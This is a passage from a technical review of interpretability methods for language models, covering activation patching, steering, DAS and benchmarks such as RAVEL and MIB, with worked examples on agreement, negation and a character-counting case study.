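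Some steering experiments don't even show that the subspace controls the model's behavior. Wang and Gao (2026), in *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology*, conclude that a vision-language model relies on a subspace for the positions of objects. They fitted a linear probe for position at layer 12, added a vector chosen to move the probe's prediction, and read the same probe again. The prediction moved in the intended direction in 90% of trials, compared with 48% for a control vector. But the residual stream carries the added vector forward to the probe, and they chose the control vector so that the probe could not detect it. They measured the probe's prediction rather than the model's answers, so the result mostly follows from how they built the vectors.

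### Installation, removal and rescue

Che and Li's tests use matched pairs of inputs. The target input c₁ should show more of some behaviour than the comparison input c₀, and the coordinate naturally takes the values Z₁ and Z₀ on them. Let Y(c, z) be the behaviour on input c when the experimenter sets the coordinate to z. The natural contrast is the average difference between the two unedited inputs,

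Δ = E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)].

There are three tests:

- Installation runs the comparison input with the target's value.
- Removal runs the target input with the comparison's value.
- Downstream rescue edits the target input's activations at an earlier point in the model, which changes both the coordinate and the behaviour. It then restores the coordinate's original value further on, with the earlier edit still in place.

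With Y_U for the behaviour under the upstream edit alone and Y_UR for the behaviour after the restoration, the strengths are

ρ_install = E[Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ

ρ_remove = E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ

ρ_rescue = E[Y_UR − Y_U] / E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y_U].

The sufficiency strength is ρ_install. The use strength is the larger of ρ_remove and ρ_rescue.

For a linear subspace, installation and removal are interchange interventions in opposite directions. They are scored by how much they change the behaviour rather than by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

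Suppose the behaviour is the score for *are* minus the score for *is*, with these made-up averages:

| Run | Score gap |
| --- | --- |
| Singular sentence | −3 |
| Singular sentence with the plural value installed | 3 |
| Plural sentence | 5 |
| Plural sentence with the singular value written in | 3 |
| Plural sentence after an upstream edit | 1 |
| The same, with the plural value restored | 4 |

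The natural contrast is 5 − (−3) = 8. Installation moves the gap by 6, so the sufficiency strength is 6/8 = 0.75. Removal moves it by 2, which gives 2/8 = 0.25. The upstream edit lowers the gap by 4 and the restoration recovers 3 of that, so rescue gives 3/4 = 0.75. The use strength is therefore 0.75.

Rescue has a different denominator from the other two measures, so if the upstream edit has only a small effect, a high rescue strength describes only a small part of the behaviour. Taking the larger of two noisy estimates tends to overstate how much the model uses the subspace, so the separate estimates and their confidence intervals are worth reading.

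### Why removal and rescue can disagree

Suppose two components, A and B, each carry the subject's number, and the candidate subspace covers only A. If a plural value in either component is enough to produce a plural verb, removal scores 0 because B is still plural. But rescue scores 1, because an upstream edit that sets both components to singular makes the verb singular, and restoring A alone makes it plural again.

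If the model produces a plural verb only when both components are plural, the results reverse. Removal scores 1, but rescue scores 0 because B is still singular after the experimenter restores A.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe these two cases as OR and AND circuits. Che and Li cite the paper to explain why a low score on one test doesn't rule out use. But Heimersheim and Nanda say that restoration tests what is sufficient to bring a behaviour back, and removal tests what is necessary to maintain it. In the OR case, A can get a perfect rescue score even if the output doesn't depend on A at all while B is intact, so calling this "use" is partly a choice of definition.

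Restoration also gets easier later in the model. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes *Nobel Peace* with *Prize*. An attention head copies *Nobel* to the position of *Peace*, and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring only the neuron recovers the answer, because its value already reflects everything before it, while restoring only the head does not. A high rescue score at a late layer is therefore evidence that the effect passes through that point, but it reveals little about the computation that led up to it.

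### The unknown-entity feature

Che and Li first reproduced the evidence for Ferrando and colleagues' feature. On 800 held-out entities, its value separated known from unknown with an AUC of 0.745. Without steering, Gemma abstained (gave no substantive answer) on 33% of 400 questions about unknown entities. Steering at α = 400 raised this to 79%, or to 92% under the original scoring rule, which searches for stock phrases.

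They then set the feature to two different values on 400 new questions, this time only at the entity's last token. One was near the 95th percentile of the feature's natural values. The other was the value the published steering reaches, almost four times the largest natural value on these questions.

| Edit | Feature's value | Abstentions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.8 (median) | 37.0% |
| High natural value | 15.5 | 38.5% |
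| Value reached by steering | 117.8 | 49.0% |

Using the natural value raised abstentions by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2. The fair comparison is the 12 points in the last row, not the earlier 46, because the published steering also edits the tokens after the entity.

A second experiment tested a companion feature that is active on known entities. Across 500 pairs of names, Gemma was 11.2 points more accurate when a question used the common name, such as *Battlefield Play4Free*, than when it used a rare alias, such as *BFP4F*. Copying the whole residual-stream vector from the common name to the rare one recovered 10.6 of those points, so the information was present at that position. Copying only the feature's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

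In swaps between 148 matched pairs of known and unknown entities, installing the unknown-entity feature's value reproduced 0.12 of the natural difference in abstention, and removing it eliminated 0.07. For the known-entity feature, the corresponding fractions were 0.05 and 0.20. None of the four effects differed clearly from zero, but the intervals are wide. The interval for installing the unknown-entity feature's value runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so these swaps alone do not rule out that the feature carries a third of the difference. The dose and alias experiments provide stronger evidence against it.

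Che and Li included a positive control, because a null result would mean little if edits at natural values never changed anything. They fitted a refusal direction in the same model to prompts that differed only in an instruction to answer or refuse. Setting the coordinate along this direction to its average for the refusal prompts, at one layer and token, raised refusals by 29 points. The opposite edit lowered them by only 6 points, whereas deleting the direction at every layer and position lowered them by 45. Small edits at natural values can have large effects, but removal at one token may greatly understate how much the model depends on a direction.

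### Dense directions and agreement features

The autoencoder might have split the model's representation of familiarity badly, so Che and Li also tested the mean difference between known and unknown entities, fitted at layer 15 in Gemma 2 2B and in Llama 3.1 8B. To include a case that was likely to succeed, they tested 147 autoencoder features in Pythia-70M that Samuel Marks and colleagues had linked to subject–verb agreement.

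| Representation | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiarity direction, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Familiarity direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Agreement features, decoder update | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Agreement features, encoder-constrained update | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.56 |

In Llama, inserting the value from an unknown entity nearly produces the natural rate of abstention, but removing it has little effect. In Gemma, removing it eliminates most of the contrast, but inserting it reproduces only a quarter of it.

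The two rows for agreement use the same features and the same requested values. An autoencoder reads each feature along an encoder direction and writes it along a different decoder direction. The decoder update adds the requested change along the decoder directions. Because the encoder directions overlap, the encoder then reads slightly different values from those requested. The encoder-constrained update searches for a change to the residual stream that makes the encoder read almost exactly the requested value for every feature. It matched the requested values far more accurately but reproduced less of the behaviour. Later layers read the residual stream, not the encoder's output, so matching the encoder's values does not guarantee a match in what those layers receive.

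The agreement scores are strong, and Che and Li obtained them on nouns not used to choose the features. Random feature sets of the same size moved the score gap by at most 0.65, against a natural contrast of 7.32. But the test was easy. The sentence openings were as short as *The nurse*, so the edited token was the noun itself, and the edit covered the output of all six layers at the position where the model predicts the verb. The upstream edit lowered the gap by only 1.21, so the rescue score of 0.88 applies to only about a sixth of the natural contrast. The result supports a claim about a large set of features throughout the model, but not about a small subspace at one layer.

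### Interaction effects

The opposite results in Llama and Gemma are less mysterious once we separate a component's own contribution from its interaction with everything else. Let m be the coordinate in the subspace and b the contribution of the rest of the model. Suppose the output is

Y = 2m + b + 3mb,

where m and b are both 0 on the comparison input and both 1 on the target.

| | b = 0 | b = 1 |
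| --- | --- | --- |
| m = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| m = 1 | 2 | 6 |

Installation changes m while b stays at 0, so the output rises from 0 to 2. Removal changes m while b stays at 1, so the output falls from 6 to 1. Changing m therefore has an effect of 2 in one test and 5 in the other, and the difference of 3 comes from the product term.

For any output pm + qb + rmb, the two effects are (m₁ − m₀)(p + rb₀) and (m₁ − m₀)(p + rb₁). They differ by

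r(m₁ − m₀)(b₁ − b₀),

which is zero only if there is no product term or if m or b is the same on both inputs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the general version for transformers. The removal effect always equals the installation effect plus the interaction, the same quantity that their curvature bound limits:

Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀) + Y(c₀, Z₀).

They call the installation effect "pure", but which effect is pure depends on which input we treat as the baseline. If we swap the two inputs, the pure effect in the example has size 5 instead of 2. With a singular and a plural sentence, we have no reason to prefer either one as the baseline.

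Dividing the interaction by Δ gives ρ_remove − ρ_install, so Che and Li's counts reveal how large it was:

| Input and value of the direction | Abstentions, Llama | Abstentions, Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known entity, own value | 30% | 30% |
| Known entity, value from unknown entity | 70% | 38% |
| Unknown entity, value from known entity | 72% | 41% |
| Unknown entity, own value | 75% | 58% |

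The interaction is −37 points in Llama and +9.5 in Gemma. Llama looks like the OR case, since either the direction or the rest of the activation is enough for a high rate of abstention. Gemma looks more like the AND case. However, redundancy can't fully explain the Llama result, because redundancy would produce a high rescue score and the score was only 0.26.

The two models may combine the information in the same way. Suppose the direction and the rest of the activation each add 2 to an internal score, and the model abstains when the score passes a threshold. Either contribution is enough if the threshold is 1, but the model needs both if it is 3. A yes-or-no outcome can therefore create an interaction even when the contributions simply add up. The agreement experiment measured a score gap instead. Its interaction was 0.03 with the decoder update but 1.33 with the encoder-constrained update,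 so a continuous measure doesn't guarantee a small interaction.

So a single patching score doesn't measure a subspace's share of an effect. In the example with the product term, the total effect is 6. Measured by removal, m accounts for 5/6 of it and b for 4/6, which adds up to 150%. Measured by installation, they account for 2/6 and 1/6, or 50% in total. The interaction of 3 belongs to m and b jointly, and no further patching can divide it between them.

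The distortion can be large in real models. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured one of the name mover heads from the task with *Anna* and *Tom*. Installing its output raised the gap between the two names' scores by 2.58, more than for any other head. The interaction was −2.28, so removing its output lowered the gap by only 0.29, which ranked the head twelfth. The heads that detect the repeated name had almost no effect when installed alone and contributed nearly everything through the interaction.

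Scores for separate parts can't be added either. Removing the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the gap by 4.75, and removing all the other heads lowered it by 1.44, but removing both groups together lowered it by only 3.68. The other heads favour the right name while the circuit is intact and the wrong name when it is gone. Anyone reporting that a subspace "accounts for 75%" of an effect should therefore state the direction of the swap and give the score for the opposite direction too.

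## Which variable the subspace carries

The experimenter supplies the variable's name in every test described so far, so a subspace can pass them all even if the name is wrong. For example, a subspace that carries the nearest noun's number would pass as carrying the subject's number if no test sentence contained an attractor. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, point out why IIA doesn't detect this. IIA depends only on the output that the algorithm predicts after a swap, not on how the algorithm computes it. Two algorithms that predict the same outputs therefore get the same score, even if they store different variables.

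### A "truth" subspace that carried the model's answer

*Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* (ICML 2026) applied DAS, which trains a subspace on the outputs of swaps, to three instruction-tuned language models that had to verify arithmetic. DAS found a subspace that seemed to store whether the arithmetic was true, and intervening on it could turn wrong answers into right ones. But on held-out examples, a probe for the truth performed at chance on this subspace, while a probe for the model's own prediction was perfectly accurate. The study concludes that the subspace encodes a bias in the model's predictions.

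The steering result is weaker evidence than it seems. When "true" and "false" are the only answers, reversing a wrong answer always makes it right. Steering a subspace that stores only the model's verdict can therefore correct mistakes as well as steering one that stores the correct answer.

The two probe results also constrain each other, because a probe that reads the model's prediction perfectly can be used to guess the truth, and it will be right as often as the model is. If the model were right on 80% of the held-out examples, a well-fitted truth probe would also reach about 80%. A score at chance implies that either the model was right about half the time on these examples or the probe was badly fitted. In the first case, the examples were well suited to the question, because truth and prediction differed on about half of them.

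The study found that asking the models to reason step by step corrected their answers by bypassing the subspace, which would be surprising if the models stored arithmetic truth there.

Even if the subspace carries the model's answer, the correct answer may be stored elsewhere in the activations. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) trained simple probes on a model's activations during three-digit addition. The probes recovered both the model's answer and the correct sum, whether or not the model was right. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) fitted two linear probes on the same residual-stream vector, one for the correct option and one for the option the model chooses, and found that their subspaces were misaligned. DAS is likely to find the subspace for the chosen option, because it is trained to find subspaces that control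 the output.

### Pairs that separate rival variables

Suppose a subspace perfectly carries variable B, but the experimenter computes the expected outputs from variable A. If A and B predict the same output on 90% of the pairs, A scores 90% even though it is the wrong variable. Only the other 10% of pairs can reveal the mistake, because B scores 100% on them and A scores 0%.

Swaps also fail for other reasons, which makes the mistake harder to see. An overall score of 93% on 1,000 pairs could be 97% on the 900 pairs where the rivals agree and 57% on the 100 where they differ. The 57% has a standard error of about five points, so it is clearly a failure, but it isn't visible in the overall score. Any report should therefore include a separate score for the pairs where the rivals differ. Directions fitted to a single pair of facts are the extreme case.

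In arithmetic verification, the subspace could carry at least three variables: whether the statement is true, whether the model will judge it true, or whether the output token is *True*. Separating the last two requires a second wording of the question. The base prompt is "20 + 30 = 60. Is this sum right?", which the model correctly answers with *False*. The source prompts vary the sum and the question, and the last three columns give the output expected after the swap if the subspace carries each variable.

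| Source sum | Source question | Source output | Truth | Model's verdict | Output token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True, model accepts it | Is it right? | *True* | *True* | *True* | *True* |
| False, model accepts it | Is it right? | *True* | *False* | *True* | *True* |
| True, model accepts it | Is it wrong? | *False* | *True* | *True* | *False* |
| False, model accepts it | Is it wrong? | *False* | *False* | *True* | *False* |

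The first row is the obvious experiment, but it doesn't distinguish between the candidate variables. The second row distinguishes truth from the other candidates, the third distinguishes the token, and the fourth distinguishes the model's verdict. A swap with no effect would also leave the output at *False*, so the set also needs reversed pairs, with a true sum as the base and sources that the model rejects.

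The second and fourth rows need sums that the model gets wrong. Experimenters often discard such inputs so that they can distinguish errors in their explanation from errors by the model. The truth and the model's verdict are then identical on every remaining input, so no swap can show which one the subspace carries.

Which variable a subspace carries also depends on where its training labels come from. Muratore and Mathis trained a subspace on the model's own answers. On science questions, it tracked those answers, including the wrong ones, better than a subspace trained on the correct answers did.

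### Controls for negation

In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, a study of negation, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) designed separating pairs for each variable in a proposed algorithm. The model reads some assumptions and a claim, and answers T (the claim must be true), F (it must be false) or U (unknown). Given *John did not visit PlaceA*, the answer is F for *John visited PlaceA* and U for *John visited PlaceB*. The algorithm has four variables: the polarity of the assumption (affirmative or negated), the polarity of the claim, whether the two polarities agree, and whether the two sentences describe the same event. They trained a 64-dimensional DAS subspace for each variable in Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini.

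To see how the controls work for the claim's polarity, take a base in which both sentences are affirmative and describe the same event, so the answer is T. The rivals predict these outputs after the swap:

| Source assumption | Source claim | Claim's polarity | Assumption's polarity | Agreement, or copying the source's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| affirmative | negated | F | T | F |
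| negated | negated | F | F | T |
| negated | affirmative | T | F | F |

Each rival differs from the claim's polarity in two of the three rows. Doan and colleagues report the lowest IIA across the controls and call it confirmatory IIA. Scores of 99%, 99% and 30% would give a confirmatory IIA of 30%, although their average is 76%.

The best confirmatory scores at each position were:

| Variable | End of the claim (Phi, Qwen) | Answer position (Phi, Qwen) |
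| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim's polarity | 77%, 88% | 52%, 13% |
| Assumption's polarity | 68%, 70% | 42%, 15% |
| Agreement of polarities | 99.8%, 99.9% | 99%, 99% |
| Same event | 88%, 91% | 69%, 63% |

Qwen's subspace for the claim's polarity at the answer position is a second example of a subspace that affects the model's output but is labeled with the wrong variable. Replacing its contents with those from random test examples lowered accuracy by 37.5 percentage points more than doing the same to a random subspace of equal size. The model evidently depends on something in the subspace, but a score of 13% rules out the claim's polarity as a description of it.

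The scores above 99% for agreement also need careful interpretation, because they come only from source sentences that describe the same event as the base. Doan and colleagues also tested sources about different events. When such a source had the opposite agreement value from the base, the swap reversed the answer at least 99.6% of the time, as predicted. When it had the same value, the answer should have stayed the same, but it did in only 0.1–13.5% of cases. Sources about a different event therefore usually changed the answer, whichever agreement value they had.

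The training pairs may explain this. They included different-event sources with the opposite value but none with the same value, so DAS could lower its loss by reversing the answer whenever the events differed. Separating pairs therefore belong in both the training data and the test.

When the events match, agreement of polarities and the true-or-false decision always coincide, and Doan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish the two. They did rule out a simpler explanation, that the subspace carries the presence of a word such as *not*. The agreement subspace, trained only on *did not*, scored at least 98.3% when they swapped its contents into sentences with other forms of negation, including *failed to*, which contains no negation word.

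### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

A subspace labelled "country" might hold everything the model knows about a city. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark to detect this. The experimenter copies the candidate subspace from *Tokyo* into *Paris* and asks several questions. If the subspace stores the continent and nothing else, *Paris is in the continent of* should continue with *Asia*, but *People in Paris speak* should still continue with *French*. The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, and has three scores:

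- Cause: the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the source's value.
- Iso: the share that leave the other attributes unchanged, averaged over those attributes.
- Disentangle: the average of Cause and Iso.

In Llama2-7B, the Disentangle scores on new entities and on new prompt wordings were:

| Method | New entities | New wordings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
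| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

If the model answers every question correctly beforehand, making no intervention gives an Iso score of 100% and a Cause score of about 0%, so the Disentangle score is about 50%. DAS scored only 6 or 7 points above this baseline, and the autoencoder scored below it. Cause and Iso are more informative when reported separately.

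Ordinary DAS trains only for Cause. Swapping the subspace it found for continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Multi-task DAS adds a loss for every attribute that should stay fixed, which removed most such side effects. Larger subspaces generally raised Cause and lowered Iso.

Huang and colleagues tried five supervised methods, and none of them separated country from language or latitude from longitude. One explanation for country and language is that the subspace has the wrong name and stores something like "the culture of the place". Another is that the model computes the language from the country, in which case a perfect swap of the country ought to change the language too. The isolation test assumes that the model looks up each attribute independently, so a failure could mean that either the name or this assumption is wrong.

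### The MIB benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) applies separating pairs to a wider range of tasks. In the multiple-choice tasks, the rival variables are the position of the correct option and the letter the model will output. Suppose the correct option is fourth in the base, where the letters are A, B, C and D, and second in the source, where the letters are K, M, Q and S. Swapping the position should produce B, the base's second letter, while swapping the answer letter should produce M.

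For two-digit addition, the variable is the carry. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, removing the carry should change the answer from 42 to 32, whereas copying the source's answer would give 77.

DAS performed best overall, and autoencoder features did no better than the raw coordinates of the activation. The table gives the IIA of DAS, first averaged over layers and then at the best layer.

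| Variable | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer letter, easy science questions | 88%, 94% | 88%, 99% |
| Position of the answer, same questions | 76%, 88% | 74%, 84% |
| Carry, two-digit addition | 31%, 35% | 54%, 65% |

The multiple-choice results support a separate representation of position. The carry results are poor, and they don't show whether the models compute a carry in some other form or add numbers in a different way. As in RAVEL, the evaluation generally covers only inputs that the model answers correctly, so it can't distinguish a subspace that carries the right answer from one that carries the model's own answer.

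Newer methods have reached similar or higher scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial gains from non-linear maps, but these are hard to interpret without a baseline from an untrained network. The method in *From Directions to Regions* (2026), which describes activations by local regions instead of global directions, beat the other unsupervised methods and often came close to the supervised ones. Muratore and Mathis matched supervised alignment at equal data and training budget without a hand-built list of pairs. The experimenter specifies only the possible answers and how a swap should change them.

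### Sorting inputs by where a description holds

An intermediate IIA may mean that the named variable is right for some inputs and wrong for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for those inputs in four steps:

1. Keep the inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate subspace, for example with DAS.
3. Link two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted output, and search for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked.
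4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

The first test used a GPT-2 small model fine-tuned to compute y = (a and b) or c, where a, b and c are each true half the time. At one early site, DAS found a subspace for y with an IIA of about 78%. Sorting the inputs into groups showed that the largest group consisted mainly of cases where "a and b" is false and y therefore equals c, so the subspace apparently carried c.

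The observed score of 78% under the name "y" supports this, because it is close to what swapping c alone would give. When the source's c is true, which is half the time, swapping c alone gives the output expected under the name "y". When it is false, the outputs match only if base and source have the same value of "a and b", which has probability 1/16 + 9/16 = 5/8. A subspace that carries only c should therefore score 1/2 + 1/2 × 5/8 = 81%.

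Li and colleagues then repeated the procedure on "a and b" and found separate subspaces for it and for its parts. This favours the formula above over "(a or c) and (b or c)", which gives the same answers but uses different intermediate variables.

In the second test, Gemma 2 2B read ten clauses such as *John fills a cup with beer* and had to say who filled which container. The proposed variable, the position of the relevant clause, worked for the first three clauses and the last one but not for the six in between. IIA was 90% on inputs selected by a rule based on position alone and 98% on inputs selected by a classifier that used autoencoder features.

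The third result is less informative than it appears. A multi-task DAS subspace for the language of a city in Llama 3.1 8B had an IIA of only 14.3%, but sorting revealed groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. All the cities in such a group share a language, so swapping the language between them should change nothing, and a subspace with no effect would also pass. Li and colleagues interpret the subspace as separating a few major languages without storing language in general. Even that interpretation can't be supported without successful swaps between English and Spanish. A high score within a group is good evidence only if the variable takes different values within that group, as c did in the logic task.

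### How much of the choice is the researcher's

All these tests compare variables that somebody has proposed, so a variable that nobody proposes is never tested. Critics of causal interpretability argue that the choice of variable is therefore a human judgement made before the experiment, and that no experiment can validate it. Causal methods need well-defined variables to start with and can't supply them. For example, "the model thinks the statement is true" could refer to the model's next token, its answer after reasoning, or its answer under most rewordings, and each definition gives different labels.

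Researchers who use these methods concede much of this. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, note that infinitely many algorithms solve any task, since one can always add useless steps. Mueller and colleagues warn that a model's concepts may not match those people use for the same task. Doan and colleagues say their controls select among candidate variables at a given place but don't recover a unique one.

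Researchers choose which variables to test, but their hopes don't determine which one scores highest. Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, and compared candidate intermediate variables using subspaces of the same size. Through layer 4, swaps of each separate number worked. In the middle layers, the sum X + Y scored higher than X + Z or Y + Z, probably because the model reads the numbers from left to right. By layer 11, only swaps of the total still worked.

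Choosing the variable with the highest score would be a mistake. The total X + Y + Z scored 100% in every layer, including those where the model had not yet added anything, because a subspace that holds all three numbers also determines their sum. The successful swaps of single numbers show that the early layers store them separately.

Competing names for the variable also imply different results on tasks that weren't used to find the subspace. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) trained separate DAS subspaces for reporting and for reasoning, then tested whether each controls its own task and not the other. It also tested whether subspaces transfer between different types of context, counting only the effect beyond that of random subspaces and simpler swaps. There is no particular reason to expect a subspace that merely fits the training outputs to pass such tests.

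The reply doesn't help when two variables agree on every available input. For example, when the events match, whether the polarities are the same always agrees with the true-or-false decision. New inputs or a different answer format may separate the two variables. If no possible input could separate them, we would predict the same model behaviour under either name, and choosing between the names would be a matter of convenience.

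## Combining the tests

A false claim about a subspace can pass any of the tests described so far, so researchers usually run several. Agreement between tests is good evidence only if they can go wrong for different reasons, because otherwise a single flaw can let a false claim pass all of them.

### What a second pass adds

Suppose that before any testing, there is a 20% chance that a subspace stores the named variable, and that a test passes 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones (invented rates). A true claim is three times as likely to pass as a false one, so a pass multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 3.

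| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| One pass | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Passes on two independent tests | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| Passes on three independent tests | 6.75 | 0.87 |
| Two passes on the same test | 0.75 | 0.43 |

Repeating a test adds no evidence, because a false claim that passed once will pass again. Most pairs of tests fall between this case and full independence. If 80% of the false claims that pass one test also pass the next, compared with 90% of true claims, the second pass multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.8, and the probability that the claim is true rises from 0.43 to 0.46.

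Some failures are also stronger evidence than others. After two independent passes, failing a third test of the same quality lowers the probability from 0.69 to 0.24. Failing ablation is weaker evidence, because true claims often fail it when the model has a second copy of the variable. If only half of true claims pass ablation, failing it lowers the probability only from 0.69 to 0.62.

Different tests can share a flaw. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, a direction that affects the output through a dormant pathway passes both a swap test and an ablation test. All the decoding methods can also detect leftover information that no later layer uses.

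### When the search and the score share an objective

DAS trains a subspace to produce the outputs that IIA counts as correct, so a high IIA after DAS mainly shows that the optimization worked. Testing on held-out pairs guards against memorization, but a direction could still push every input towards the predicted answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found that testing on held-out pairs helps little. At the last position of the last layer's output, swapping the whole vector changes the score gap exactly as much as replacing the entire input. On held-out prompts from the RAVEL benchmark, DAS directions had a larger effect than this full swap in 223 of the 224 cases where a larger effect was possible. The excess often disappeared when the test sentences had a different construction from the training sentences, so a new construction is a more independent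 test than new names.

They also examined 4,630 places in six models, where a place is one region of the sentence at one layer. Swapping the whole vector at these places had no detectable positive effect, either alone or together with another part of the sentence, but DAS still found a direction with a significant effect at 4,300 of them. If the models don't use these places, and any significant DAS effect counts as a pass, the false-positive rate is 93%. A pass would then raise the probability from 0.2 to 0.21 at most. Most of the effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the input, so a test that required a large effect would do better.

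Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of a whole-vector swap alongside every learned swap, because the whole-vector swap involves no training. In one of their examples, a movie review given to Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping the DAS direction at the verb *cherished* in layer 10 had 86% of the effect of replacing the input, while swapping the whole vector had 9%. When they repeated the DAS swap with all later attention patterns fixed at their values from the unedited run, its effect fell to 9%. Most of the DAS swap's extra effect had come from changes in where the model attended.

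Swaps are a more independent check when the researcher finds the candidate subspace without using the model's outputs. If the subspace comes from the class means of balanced sentences and swaps within it score well, optimization can't explain the score. Both steps can still mislabel the variable in the same way if neither set of sentences includes attractors.

### Character counting as a full case

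Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, combined several kinds of evidence for one subspace. They studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where lines break in fixed-width text. The variable is the number of characters in the current line, from 1 to 150, which the model has to compute because it receives tokens rather than characters.

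To recover the subspace, they rewrapped ordinary prose at line widths from 15 to 150 characters. They averaged the layer 2 residual stream for each of the 150 character counts and ran a principal component analysis on the averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance, and the averages formed a twisting curve within them. A linear regression had predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, which could easily have suggested that one direction was enough.

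They also used a sparse dictionary of features that had been trained for general use. Ten of its features responded to particular ranges of the count, and reconstructing the activations from those ten alone gave nearly the same curve. This is a useful check on the principal component analysis, but it is only decoding evidence.

Gurnee and colleagues ran an ablation and an edit to test whether later layers read the curve. In the ablation, they set the leading components to zero at one early layer and compared the effect with that of ablating random subspaces of the same dimension. Removing the count subspace greatly increased the model's loss only when the next token was a line break, whereas general damage would have raised the loss on other tokens too. This pattern is more informative than the comparison with random subspaces, which may carry much less of the activation.

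For the edit, they used a prompt whose last line ends with *also called*, 42 characters in. The next word should be *aluminum*, which with its space and full stop needs ten more characters. The earlier lines imply a limit of 50, so the model should break the line. To install a different count c, they changed the activation to

h′ = h + P(μ_c − μ_42),

where μ_c is the average activation for count c and P projects onto the six-dimensional subspace. They applied this at three adjacent early layers and at the last two tokens, with the count at the second-to-last token set six lower to keep the two consistent. The edit was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Because the installed values are averages of natural activations, this comes close to a test at natural values.

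They then traced which components write the count. The summed output of five attention heads in layer 0 predicts the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97. Each of these five heads attends to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line and then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output therefore gives a rough estimate of the line's length, and the head corrects this estimate for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.

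Other heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, read the count and compare it with the line width. In the residual stream, the cosine between the probe directions for the count and the width is at most about 0.25. A boundary head's query and key matrices determine where it attends. After multiplication by these matrices, the cosine is close to 1 when the count is slightly below the width. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the line is nearly full. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

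The last piece of evidence comes from an experiment that changed only the text of the prompt, so an unnatural activation can't explain the result. Some of the counting heads also respond to the characters *@@*, which mark positions in listings of code changes. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted *@@* into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it, and the model no longer predicted the line break, which it had previously given a probability of 0.79. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the pairs that drew more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt the prediction more. However, this is evidence about the heads that write the count, and only indirectly about the subspace.

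Gurnee and colleagues caution that models can store more features than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. A subspace fitted to one variable may then hold parts of many others, and ablating it removes those too. They consider the risk smaller here because the count subspace is active on most tokens, which leaves less room for other features. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. Some count features also respond differently depending on the line width, so the subspace may hold more than the count.

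The evidence has two other gaps. The edit of the count used only one prompt, and the number of characters since the last line break is hard to distinguish from the number of tokens. The two are closely correlated, and the layer 0 heads start from something like a token count. These heads then correct for token length, which suggests that the variable is the character count, but testing on lines with the same number of tokens and different numbers of characters would separate the two more directly.

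### Three questions about correctness

Cho and colleagues study whether a model's activations encode the correctness of an answer, and they use each method to address a different question. Steering tests whether the direction affects the output, erasure tests whether the subspace is necessary, and DAS measures how many dimensions carry the effect. They warn against treating the three as joint evidence for a low-dimensional subspace, since only DAS limits the number of dimensions.

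The experiments don't fully answer these questions. Steering is the only one of the three experiments that runs the model. In Qwen2-7B, moving from the strongest negative edit to the strongest positive one lowered the share of wrong answers from 61% to 52%, while random and orthogonal directions changed it by less than one percentage point. The controls were less clean in Gemma-2-2B, where the learned direction improved answers by 2.8 points but an orthogonal direction worsened them by 4.5. Even with clean controls, steering would only support the claim that the direction can control the model's answers.

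The erasure experiment removed one direction, and a probe's AUC fell to 0.48–0.51 in all five models. This shows that the direction is necessary for the probe, but not that it is necessary for the model's answers. The theorem in *LEACE* about equal class means also makes the drop in AUC almost mathematically certain.

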